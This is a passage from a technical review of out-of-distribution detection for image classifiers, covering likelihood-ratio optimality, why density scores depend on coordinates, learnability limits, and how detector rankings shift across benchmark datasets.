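The argument doesn't apply outside the support of the ID distribution (the part of the input space where ID data can occur). Suppose a fourth region, D, never contains ID inputs. A detector can place D anywhere in its order without changing the relative order of A, B and C. A detector that places D at the top has an AUROC of 1 for outliers in D, and one that places it at the bottom has an AUROC of 0. A detector that placed everything outside the support at the top would have an AUROC of 1 against every outlier distribution there, so one detector can be best against all outliers outside the support.

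However, ID data can't show which score that is. Two detectors that differ only in D give identical scores to every ID input, so no amount of ID test data can distinguish them. An engineer could compare their scores on an input from D, but would still need to know that outliers occur in D and ID inputs don't. A finite sample can't establish that, because a region with no sampled inputs may still contain rare ID inputs. If one ID input in 1,000 falls in a region, a training set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of including none from that region.

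### The best score when the outliers are known

If an engineer does know the ID density $p_{\text{in}}$ and the outlier density $p_{\text{out}}$, there is a best score. Flagging a small region adds false alarms in proportion to its ID probability and catches outliers in proportion to its outlier probability. To catch the most outliers for a given number of false alarms, one should start with the regions that offer the most outliers per false alarm. That means ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio,

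$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ratio gives the highest TPR at every FPR, so it maximises the AUROC and also minimises the FPR at a 95% TPR. The disagreements between measures in the previous section therefore arise only among scores that are not optimal.

With an equal mix of outliers in A and C, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 in A, 0 in B and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in C, so the best order is B, A, C. This order ranks A at 0.55 and C at 0.90, for an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.575 for the two earlier detectors. No detector can do better on this mixture, because the outliers share their regions with ID inputs. A low AUROC may therefore come from overlap between outliers and ID inputs rather than from a poor detector.

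Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give the same result in Bayesian form. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are outliers, the probability that $x$ is one of them is

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi\, s^*(x)}}.$$

This increases with $s^*(x)$ at any prevalence, so the best order stays the same even though the probabilities change.

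Conversely, every bounded score $s(x)$ is the best possible detector for some outlier distribution. If $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is proportional to $e^{s(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$, the likelihood ratio is proportional to $e^{s(x)}$, which puts inputs in the same order as $s(x)$. Zhang and Wischik apply this construction to the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. They know of no work on what the corresponding outliers would look like.

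If outliers are spread uniformly over the input space, $p_{\text{out}}$ is a constant and the likelihood ratio is proportional to $1/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, so the best score ranks inputs by low density. Someone who uses a density model this way is therefore acting as if outliers were uniform, a connection that Zhang and Wischik note Bishop made in 1994. If A, B and C have equal size, the first detector ranks by low density, and its AUROC of 0.60 against uniformly spread outliers is the best possible. The second detector's AUROC against them is 0.43.

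Drawing every pixel value in an image uniformly at random gives static. A perfect model of the ID density would be the ideal detector for static, but that alone doesn't make it a good detector for photographs of house numbers.

### Low density depends on the coordinates

What "uniformly spread" means also depends on how we choose to measure the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use this to argue that density-based detection can fail even when the model has learned the ID density exactly.

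Suppose the three regions are intervals of length 1, so their ID densities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Now stretch A to length 10 and leave B and C unchanged. Every input still has exactly one coordinate, so no information is lost. But A's half of the ID data is now spread over ten units, so its density falls to 0.05. Ranking the regions from highest to lowest density now gives B, C, A instead of A, B, C, so the first detector has become the second.

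The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If an invertible function $f$ gives the new coordinates, then

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1},$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ expands volume around $x$. Le Lan and Dinh propose the principle that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, whether an input counts as anomalous shouldn't depend on such a choice. A photograph shows the same object however a file encodes it, and a perfect classifier would give it the same label in any invertible encoding. Density scores violate this principle.

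They can violate it to any degree. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score bounded above zero, there are coordinates in which the ID density equals that score. The ID density must be positive throughout a convex input space. In one dimension, the function is

$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p_X(t)}{s(t)}\,dt,$$

whose slope is $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so dividing the old density by the slope leaves $s(x)$. With more dimensions it is enough to change one coordinate in this way. If $s$ is constant, the density is the same everywhere and the density score ties all inputs, for an AUROC of 0.5 against any outliers in that space.

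Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't prevent this, even for methods that learn features following a standard Gaussian, where distance from the centre might be expected to have a clear meaning. Le Lan and Dinh show how to exchange the densities of any two chosen points in two or more dimensions without changing the distribution as a whole. They rotate a small neighbourhood containing both points by an amount that fades to zero at its edge.

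The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ by the same factor, which cancels. But to use it, one has to specify $p_{\text{out}}$, which a density score leaves implicit in the choice of coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh answer several objections, including that nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector. They reply that ordinary images have already been transformed in ways nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. Manufacturers tuned the colour response of film and sensors to a reference portrait called the Shirley card, and dataset creators shrink images in arbitrary ways. In an example with ordinary colour values, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The blacks cover a thousand times as much colour space as the whites, so the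 two groups have the same density. A density score therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, although the white ones stand out to the eye. There is a case for flagging the greys, since they are the rarest, but it is harder to defend treating white and black pixels as equally normal.

Another possible remedy is to keep only meaningful features, such as an object's size, but this leaves their scales undetermined, since one can still stretch each feature separately.

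Digital images are also discrete, with whole-number pixel values, and relabelling a discrete set of inputs doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction doesn't apply directly to discrete inputs, but reply that someone still has to decide which inputs count as distinct, for instance by choosing how to split text into tokens. This reply is weaker than the original argument because a fixed image format does single out one uniform distribution, although almost every image drawn from that distribution is static.

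The last objection is that CIFAR-10 images and house numbers surely don't overlap, so a perfect density model would give every house number a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the supports overlap. This is true, but the overlap could be so slight that the best detector's AUROC would still be almost 1. They also argue more broadly that we don't know whether anomalies generally lie outside the in-distribution support, and that our intuitions about distance are unreliable for inputs with thousands of dimensions.

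### When outliers look more likely than ID data

Real density models rank some outliers as more normal than ID data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, faces and ImageNet photographs all gave house numbers a higher likelihood than their own kind of data. They found the same problem with a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. It gave 2.96 bits per dimension to new pictures of clothes and 1.83 to handwritten digits (lower means more likely).

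Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher density throughout. Glow's density is the product of a density in transformed coordinates and a volume factor like the one in the formula above. The house numbers still had the higher density when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version whose volume factor is the same for all images, although the volume factor had at first seemed to be the cause.

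They traced the effect to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, by about 20%, 11% and 21% in the three colour channels. If the log-density curves downwards around a shared mean $x_0$, data that stay closer to the mean have a higher density on average. To second order, the difference in average log-density is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{out}} - \Sigma_{\text{in}})\right\},$$

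where the $\Sigma$s are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. For the constant-volume model, this approximation predicts a higher density for house numbers at any setting of the network's weights. The explanation also has a testable consequence, which Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed: pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey raises its density. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest densities to images of a single colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

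The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge, and the calculation covers only the constant-volume model. But a perfect density can behave the same way. In an example from Zhang and Wischik, ID data come from a standard Gaussian and outliers from a Gaussian with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The low-density score ranks inputs by their distance from zero, and its AUROC is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan \varepsilon$, which is 0.06 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The likelihood ratio ranks the same inputs in reverse and has an AUROC of 0.94. If the outliers instead have a standard deviation of 10, the low-density score has an AUROC of 0.94, and the likelihood ratio computed for the narrow outliers has an AUROC of 0.06.

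The effect grows with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent standard Gaussians, nearly all images would lie about 55 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. Outliers whose numbers had a standard deviation of 0.95 would lie about 53 units away. Because each distance varies by only about 0.7, this difference would reduce the low-density score's AUROC to about 0.002. Real pixels are far from independent, but the example shows why a modest difference in variance can almost completely reverse a ranking.

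This picture suggests flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a test. ID inputs should lie in the model's typical set, where the log-density is close to its average, which need not be where the density is highest. The test needs no outliers and detected several of the datasets on which plain density had failed. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation and proposes a different test. The earlier limits still apply to both approaches. A typicality score gives higher ranks to ID inputs with unusually high densities, so it has to give lower ranks to others. Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can also make the typicality test fail.

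Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation and blame errors in the estimated density. The dispute depends largely on whether the two sources overlap. If CIFAR-10 never produces anything like a house number, the true density of house numbers is zero, and any model that assigns them a high density is wrong. If the sources do overlap, even a perfect model can rank outliers as more normal than inliers, as in the Gaussian example. Estimation error seems likely to explain part of the result for house numbers, since a collection of animals and vehicles should contain very few of them. But nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10, so the experiments can't separate the two causes. Better density estimates also wouldn't answer Le Lan and Dinh's objection.

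Several proposed remedies replace the uniform outliers with more realistic ones, as Zhang and Wischik show by rewriting each as a likelihood ratio. Serrà and colleagues, for example, noticed that simple images tend to have high densities. They therefore compare the density with $L(x)$, the number of bits that a general-purpose compressor needs for the image:

$$s(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{in}}(x) - L(x).$$

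A house number has a high density under the CIFAR-10 model but also compresses well, so subtracting $L(x)$ removes much of its advantage. This score is the likelihood ratio for outliers with density proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$, under which simple images are more common. Ren and colleagues train a second model on ID images altered to keep the background but destroy the objects, then use the ratio of the two models' densities. Another method uses a model restricted to small patches of an image as the outlier density. Each of these outlier densities is still a guess, though a more plausible one than static.

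### What a detector can learn from ID data

Perhaps a detector could avoid guessing if it had enough ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when this is possible. They consider a collection of pairs, each consisting of an ID distribution $P$ and an outlier distribution $Q$, and a class $\mathcal{R}$ of available scores. A learning algorithm sees $n$ labeled ID examples and chooses a score $\hat s$ from the class. The problem is learnable under AUROC if some algorithm satisfies

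$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{s \in \mathcal{R}} \text{AUROC}(s; P, Q) - \text{AUROC}(\hat s; P, Q)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every pair in the collection, where $\epsilon(n)$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. (Their scores are higher for ID inputs, so the signs are reversed here.) This is a demanding standard. The algorithm sees only ID data, but its competitor is the best available score for the particular outliers in the test.

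Fang and colleagues derive a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy. For two outlier distributions $Q$ and $Q'$ paired with the same ID data, the best AUROC against a mixture must equal the same mixture of the two best AUROCs:

$$\sup_{s} \text{AUROC}(s; \alpha Q + (1-\alpha) Q') = \alpha \sup_{s} \text{AUROC}(s; Q) + (1-\alpha) \sup_{s} \text{AUROC}(s; Q').$$

The AUROC of any single score is linear in this way, so the condition holds only if one score can come arbitrarily close to the best AUROC against each source. An algorithm trained only on ID data needs such a score, because the data don't indicate which source the outliers will come from.

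The three regions violate the condition. The best possible AUROC is 0.75 for outliers in A and 0.90 for outliers in C, an average of 0.825. Against an equal mix of the two, the best possible AUROC is only 0.725. The AUROC of any single score is therefore at least 0.10 below the two optima on average, however many ID examples the algorithm is given.

Fang and colleagues prove that the condition fails whenever the following hold for two outlier distributions:

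- The class $\mathcal{R}$ contains scores that do as well against each source as any function could.
- Each source overlaps with some part of the ID data that the other source doesn't reach.

So no algorithm can succeed on all possible pairs of ID and outlier distributions if the class contains two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Only classes too limited to be of interest fail this condition. A further theorem covers fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores. It shows that the problem isn't learnable if the ID distribution is discrete and there are two possible outlier sources, each producing only one input, and these are two different ID inputs.

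Keeping the outliers apart from the ID data doesn't always help. Suppose that for every input, the class contains a score that ranks that input as the most anomalous of all. Suppose also that the class has a finite VC dimension $d$, a measure of how many different patterns its scores can produce. If the number of possible inputs is at least

$$(28d + 14)\log(14d + 7),$$

the problem is unlearnable even when the two supports never overlap. For $d = 10$ this takes only about 1,500 possible inputs. Roughly, the class has a good score for each particular outlier, but it isn't flexible enough to contain one score that ranks everything outside the ID support above everything inside it.

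The positive results restrict either the inputs or the distributions. If the number of possible inputs is finite and the supports are separate, a class that can rank any single input as the most anomalous is learnable exactly when it contains a perfect score, with an AUROC of 1, for every pair. Fang and colleagues show that sufficiently large networks can satisfy this condition. No real network is close to large enough for CIFAR-sized images. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of that size, and by the previous theorem, the class's VC dimension would have to grow almost in proportion to that number.

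A more useful restriction is on how ID data and outliers together fill the input space. Suppose an equal mixture of the two has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ everywhere, relative to some fixed finite measure. Then no sizeable region is empty, so the algorithm can infer that a region without ID data must contain outliers. If the class also has a perfect score for every pair of ID and outlier distributions, can rank any input as the most anomalous, includes suitable constant scores and has a finite VC dimension, the problem is learnable. The shortfall can shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n^{1-\theta}}$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, which is close to the familiar $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $\theta$ is small.

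Fang and colleagues also consider far outliers, which they define as outliers whose support lies more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from the ID support. Detecting them is learnable with a suitable class of scores. They state that the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of ID examples grows, provided the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable. Near outliers may overlap with ID data, and the impossibility results can then apply. Fang and colleagues leave open the question of when near outliers are detectable.

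A detector can perform well and still fail the definition used in the impossibility theorems. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 against every outlier source would fail if the best scoring function for one of those sources had an AUROC of 0.99 and more ID data never closed the gap. The theorems do mean that an engineer can't justify choosing one detector over another from ID data alone. The engineer also needs either a sample of the outliers or an assumption about them, such as a minimum distance from the ID data.

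## Do rankings hold when the outlier dataset changes?

In experiments with ordinary image datasets, the ranking of detectors often changes with the outlier dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. Two detectors that order in-distribution (ID) data differently must switch ranks for some outliers, and these experiments show that such outliers need not be contrived. The ranking also depends on the ID data and the classifier, and under some conditions it hardly changes with the outliers.

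### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar and colleagues probably ran the first large test of this question. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes of similar small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers) as ID data. They took outliers from the same three datasets and four others: CelebA (celebrity faces), STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), and LSUN (scenes). They tested 16 of the 21 possible pairs, leaving out three that paired a dataset with itself and two whose classes overlapped too much. For example, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes.

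They trained the same type of classifier on each ID dataset, computed every score from the same networks, and averaged the AUROCs over three training runs. They chose all settings without using outliers. This mattered most for ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature and alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence. Choosing the size of the alteration requires outliers, so they set it to zero and fixed the temperature at 1,000. At such a high temperature, ODIN ranks images almost exactly by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit.

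The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs. When Tajwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training data, it won on only 3. No method beat any other on all 16 pairs in either experiment. The results with CIFAR-100 as ID data show both kinds of reversal (AUROC in %):

| Outliers | ODIN, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | ODIN, a tenth | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
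|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| STL-10 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.1 | 83.7 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| LSUN | 84.7 | 86.9 | 68.4 | 50.9 |
| House numbers | 81.2 | 88.1 | 52.8 | 82.3 |

Within a column, only the outlier dataset changes. With all the training data, the Mahalanobis distance leads by 6.9 points on house numbers and trails by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10. With a tenth of the training data, it is hardly better than chance on LSUN but leads by 29.5 points on house numbers.

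Tajwar and colleagues attribute the small-data losses to the covariance matrix. For a feature vector of 512 numbers, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, which have to be estimated from only 5,000 images when a tenth of CIFAR-100 is used. They also tested their own score, the average squared distance to 20 training images of the closest class, which needs no covariance matrix. It beat the Mahalanobis distance on 4 pairs with all the data and on 10 with a tenth, which supports their explanation. But the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell from 79% to 37%, so poorer features may have contributed too.

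The count of 12 wins out of 16 makes the Mahalanobis distance look stronger than it was. Five of the wins came with house numbers as ID data, where it never led by more than 0.8 points. Six of the 16 pairs used resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images make detection trivial. The Mahalanobis distance won all six of those pairs, but of the other ten, it won six and ODIN won four.

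### Reversals by construction

Tajwar and colleagues built the two artificial datasets described earlier to show that reversals needn't come from details of training or code. On one of them, a distance score has an AUROC of 100% and softmax confidence has 0%. On the other, softmax confidence has 100% and the distance score has 32.5%, a result that depends on how the points are spaced.

In the dataset that favours softmax confidence, most ID points lie on two rings, one for each class, and six stray points of one class lie around (−0.8, −0.8). The outliers lie around (0, 0), between the rings. Half of the ID points are test data. Neighbouring points are 1.7 units apart on one ring and 1.0 on the other, so a test point on a ring is at least that far from the closest training point. The outliers are about 1.1 units from the middle of the stray group. The distance score therefore ranks many of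 the outliers as more normal than the test points on the rings.

The result also depends on how one combines the distances. Averaging the squared distances to all training points in each class, then taking the smaller average, raises the AUROC on this dataset from 32.5% to 100%, because a few stray points hardly affect an average. Averaging over both classes instead lowers it to 0%, because the outliers lie between the classes. These results therefore don't show that distance scores in general suit one dataset and confidence scores the other.

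### Forty methods on the same benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 covers far more methods, about 40, on four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (photographs in 1,000 classes) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K). For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For the two ImageNet datasets, the near outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of object photographs, and the far outliers come from iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O.

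Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR outliers by content. ImageNet covers so many subjects that similarity is hard to define, so they grouped its outliers by how well detectors performed on them. The lower AUROCs for near outliers on ImageNet are therefore partly a result of the grouping.

They found that no method was best throughout. The table gives average AUROCs (in %) for four scores described earlier and for ASH, which discards most of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing its score.

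| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

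On ImageNet-1K, softmax confidence beats the nearest-neighbour score by 4.9 points on near outliers and trails it by 5.0 on far ones, with the same network and the same ID images. The same reversal occurs on ImageNet-200. The nearest-neighbour score and ASH also switch order on near outliers, where the nearest-neighbour score leads by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and trails by 7 on ImageNet-1K. However, this comparison changes the ID data and the classifier as well as the outliers, so it doesn't show which of them caused the reversal.

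Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation. They compared the test datasets in over a hundred recent papers and found no common pattern. Inconsistent testing could well have led researchers to develop methods that suit different datasets. But it can't explain why two scores computed from the same network swap ranks within the same benchmark.

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard that went online in June 2023 and covers over 35 methods and their combinations. The highest near-outlier result Zhang and colleagues reported for ImageNet-1K was 82.2%, for ASH on a classifier trained with AugMix, which varies the training images. On ImageNet-200, the same combination achieved 82.9%, below the 84.1% achieved by plain softmax confidence on a classifier trained with RegMixup.

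### When rankings agree

There is also evidence that results carry over between outlier datasets. Zhang and colleagues plotted near-outlier against far-outlier AUROC on ImageNet-1K and found the two roughly proportional, so they expect an improvement on one group to help with the other. The rank correlations below, calculated from their results table, measure whether the methods also keep the same order. They cover methods that compute outlier scores from an already trained classifier. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

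| Rankings compared | All methods | Methods above 70% AUROC in both |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near and far outliers | 0.94 (18 methods) | 0.88 (14 methods) |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, near outliers | 0.83 (19 methods) | 0.66 (15 methods) |
| ImageNet-1K, near and far outliers | 0.42 (19 methods) | −0.17 (15 methods) |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, near outliers | 0.28 (19 methods) | −0.23 (14 methods) |

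On CIFAR-10, the near-outlier ranking predicted the far-outlier ranking quite well. Rankings also carried over well from ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K, which share their outlier datasets and 200 classes. But on ImageNet-1K, the agreement between the near-outlier and far-outlier rankings comes entirely from four weak methods that did badly on both kinds of outlier. Among the 15 better methods, the near-outlier ranking is almost no help in predicting the far-outlier ranking. So a test on one kind of outlier can be enough to reject a poor method but not to choose among good ones.

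These correlations are based on fewer independent cases than methods, because softmax confidence, energy and several other scores are computed from the same logits and tend to rise and fall together.

Rankings are also fairly stable when the data sources stay the same and only the split into training and test data changes. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors on eleven pairs of ID and outlier data, with 100 random splits of each pair. It then tried cross-validation, which rotates the same data through training and testing and needs less computation. On average, cross-validation reproduced about 92% of the AUROC differences between detectors that were statistically significant at the 5% level in the 100-split experiment.

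### Digits against photographs

One of the two sets of results from Urrea-Castaño and colleagues comes from detectors that had already seen outliers. In the rows marked "with ood", they trained the classifier for five more epochs on some classes from the outlier dataset and tested it on other classes from the same dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and handwritten digits as outliers, this raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 68.6% to almost 100%.

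The relevant rows are those marked "without ood". The table compares the Mahalanobis distance with Relation, a method that builds a graph of the similarities between examples. AUROC is in %, and differences are in percentage points.

| ID data | Outliers | Mahalanobis | Relation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.1 | 89.3 | +5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 96.1 | 92.7 | +3.4 |
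| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.9 | 98.9 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Letters | 97.4 | 97.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 97.4 | 98.1 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 63.6 | +18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.0 | 82.0 | +4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 95.2 | 92.7 | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Letters | 72.0 | 77.2 | −5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Digits | 68.6 | 76.1 | −7.4 |
| Some CIFAR-100 classes | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 81.4 | 74.1 | +7.3 |

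Relation has the highest AUROC of the eight methods on all four pairs with letters or digits as outliers, and the Mahalanobis distance has the highest on all seven pairs with photographs as outliers. A paper that used only letters and digits as outliers would have ranked Relation first.

The Mahalanobis distance does much better in this table than in OpenOOD v1.5, even though Urrea-Castaño and colleagues used OpenOOD's code. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as outliers, its average AUROC is 84.1%, compared with 76.1% for energy. In OpenOOD, with the same two outlier datasets, its AUROC was 58.7% and energy's was 80.9%. The obvious difference is the classifier. OpenOOD used a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, whereas Urrea-Castaño and colleagues used a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) pretrained on ImageNet. The data splits also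 differed, but this is unlikely to explain the 25-point gap in the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that ASH, their best method on a convolutional network for ImageNet-1K, performed much worse on transformers.

A ranking is therefore specific to a combination of ID data, classifier and outliers. Pretraining also complicates the comparison. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the transformer had very probably already seen some of these "outliers".

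### Tables of measurements

The largest comparisons use tabular data, in which each input is a row of measurements, such as a patient's test results. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 methods on 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. None of the 14 unsupervised methods was statistically better than the others. These methods learn from unlabeled data that may contain anomalies, so their task differs somewhat from learning on ID data alone.

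The 57 datasets contain mixtures of anomaly types, and nobody knows the proportions. To separate the types, Han and colleagues fitted statistical models to the normal data, removed the original anomalies and generated new ones:

- Local anomalies come from the same clusters as the normal data, but with the covariance multiplied by five.
- Global anomalies have values spread uniformly over a range slightly wider than the normal data's.
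- Dependency anomalies have normal values in each column but no relation between the columns, like a record of a tall person with a very low weight.
- Clustered anomalies form groups of their own, away from the normal data.

For specific types of anomaly, the best unsupervised method did better than even methods trained on labeled anomalies. So a method can be the clear winner for one type even though no method is for the whole collection. An engineer can benefit from this only if they know which type to expect.

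Later papers have used ADBench as a standard test. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares its method with 19 others and trains them all on clean normal data, which is closer to this report's setting. It counts 121 datasets in ADBench but describes only 57 as entirely uncorrelated. Most of the others are presumably variants, since Han and colleagues made several detection tasks from a single image or text collection by treating each class in turn as normal. A method that does well on one of these tasks will often do well on the rest, so the 121 datasets provide much less evidence than 121 independent ones would.

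### How an average creates a winner

Papers usually summarise results like these with the average AUROC, which always produces a winner, barring a tie. The winner can depend on a single dataset, as in this table of invented scores:

| Outliers (invented scores) | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Textures | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Scenes | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Similar animals | 78.0 | 84.0 |
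| Average of all four | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Average without similar animals | 98.8 | 98.2 |

Detector X has a higher AUROC than Y on three of the four outlier datasets, but Y has the higher average because it does better on the fourth, which contains similar animals. Without that dataset, X would have the higher average.

The easy datasets have little influence on the average AUROC because every detector scores close to 100% on them. On digits, X misorders 0.4% of the pairs of an outlier and an ID input, and Y misorders 0.8%. Although X makes half as many mistakes, this shifts the average by only 0.1 points in X's favour, whereas the 6-point difference on similar animals shifts it by 1.5 points in Y's favour. With the geometric mean of the error rates, halving the errors would count equally on every dataset, and X would win with 2.1% against 2.8%. Both summaries are valid, and the choice between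 them depends on whether absolute or relative differences in error matter more.

The plain average of the AUROCs across outlier datasets equals the AUROC against an equal mixture of those datasets. It is the right summary for someone who expects such a mixture, but the mixture usually reflects which datasets were available. For example, the near-outlier average on ImageNet-1K weights SSB-hard and NINCO equally, although SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879.

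Rankings based on real averages can change just as easily. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used two near datasets and three far ones. Weighting all five equally puts the nearest-neighbour score ahead of softmax confidence, 82.5% to 81.5%. Weighting the near and far groups equally gives both methods an average of 80.6%. If there had been three near datasets and two far ones, all equally weighted, and each method's near and far averages had stayed the same, softmax confidence would have won by 79.7% to 78.7%.

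The small-data experiment by Tajwar and colleagues is another example. ODIN beat the Mahalanobis distance on 13 of the 16 pairs, but its average AUROC was only slightly higher, at 77.8% against 77.6%, because its two losses on house numbers were so large. Leaving out the pair of CIFAR-100 and LSUN changes the averages to 78.4% and 79.4%, which puts the Mahalanobis distance ahead. Counting wins would avoid this reversal but would give a difference of 0.3 points the same weight as one of 30.

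### Training runs and significance tests

A difference between two detectors may also come from chance variation between training runs. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR and ImageNet-200 classifier three times, up from once in the previous version. For near outliers on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across runs was 0.2 points for the nearest-neighbour score, 1.9 for ODIN and 2.4 for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance led ODIN by 1.3 points, less than either method's standard deviation. In the reversal between softmax confidence and the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet-200, the differences were 1.8 and 3.0 points, much larger than the standard deviations, which were at most about 0.2. The ImageNet-1K results come from single networks, so this variation can't be estimated from them.

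Training length can matter too. Tajwar and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 for between 50 and 500 epochs. Classification accuracy kept improving, but the AUROC with house numbers as outliers seemed to drop after 200 epochs. The AUROC also varied more between runs than the accuracy did.

Repeating the training doesn't show how a detector would do on a new outlier dataset, however. Suppose researchers test two detectors on $J$ unrelated datasets, with $R$ independent runs on each. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true difference in AUROC from one dataset to another, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs. The standard error of the average difference is then

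$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R}{J}}.$$

More runs reduce only the term $\sigma^2/R$. More test images make each dataset's AUROC more precise but also leave $\tau$ unchanged, so only more datasets can bring the standard error close to zero.

The eleven pairs from Urrea-Castaño and colleagues show how large $\tau$ can be. The Mahalanobis distance leads Relation by 2.6 points on average, but the differences have a standard deviation of 6.9. With 100 splits per pair, very little of that variation can be noise. If we treat the pairs as independent, the standard error is 2.1 and the 95% confidence interval is −2.0 to 7.3 points. We can therefore be confident that the Mahalanobis distance is better on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and that Relation is better against digits, but we don't know which would be better on the next dataset.

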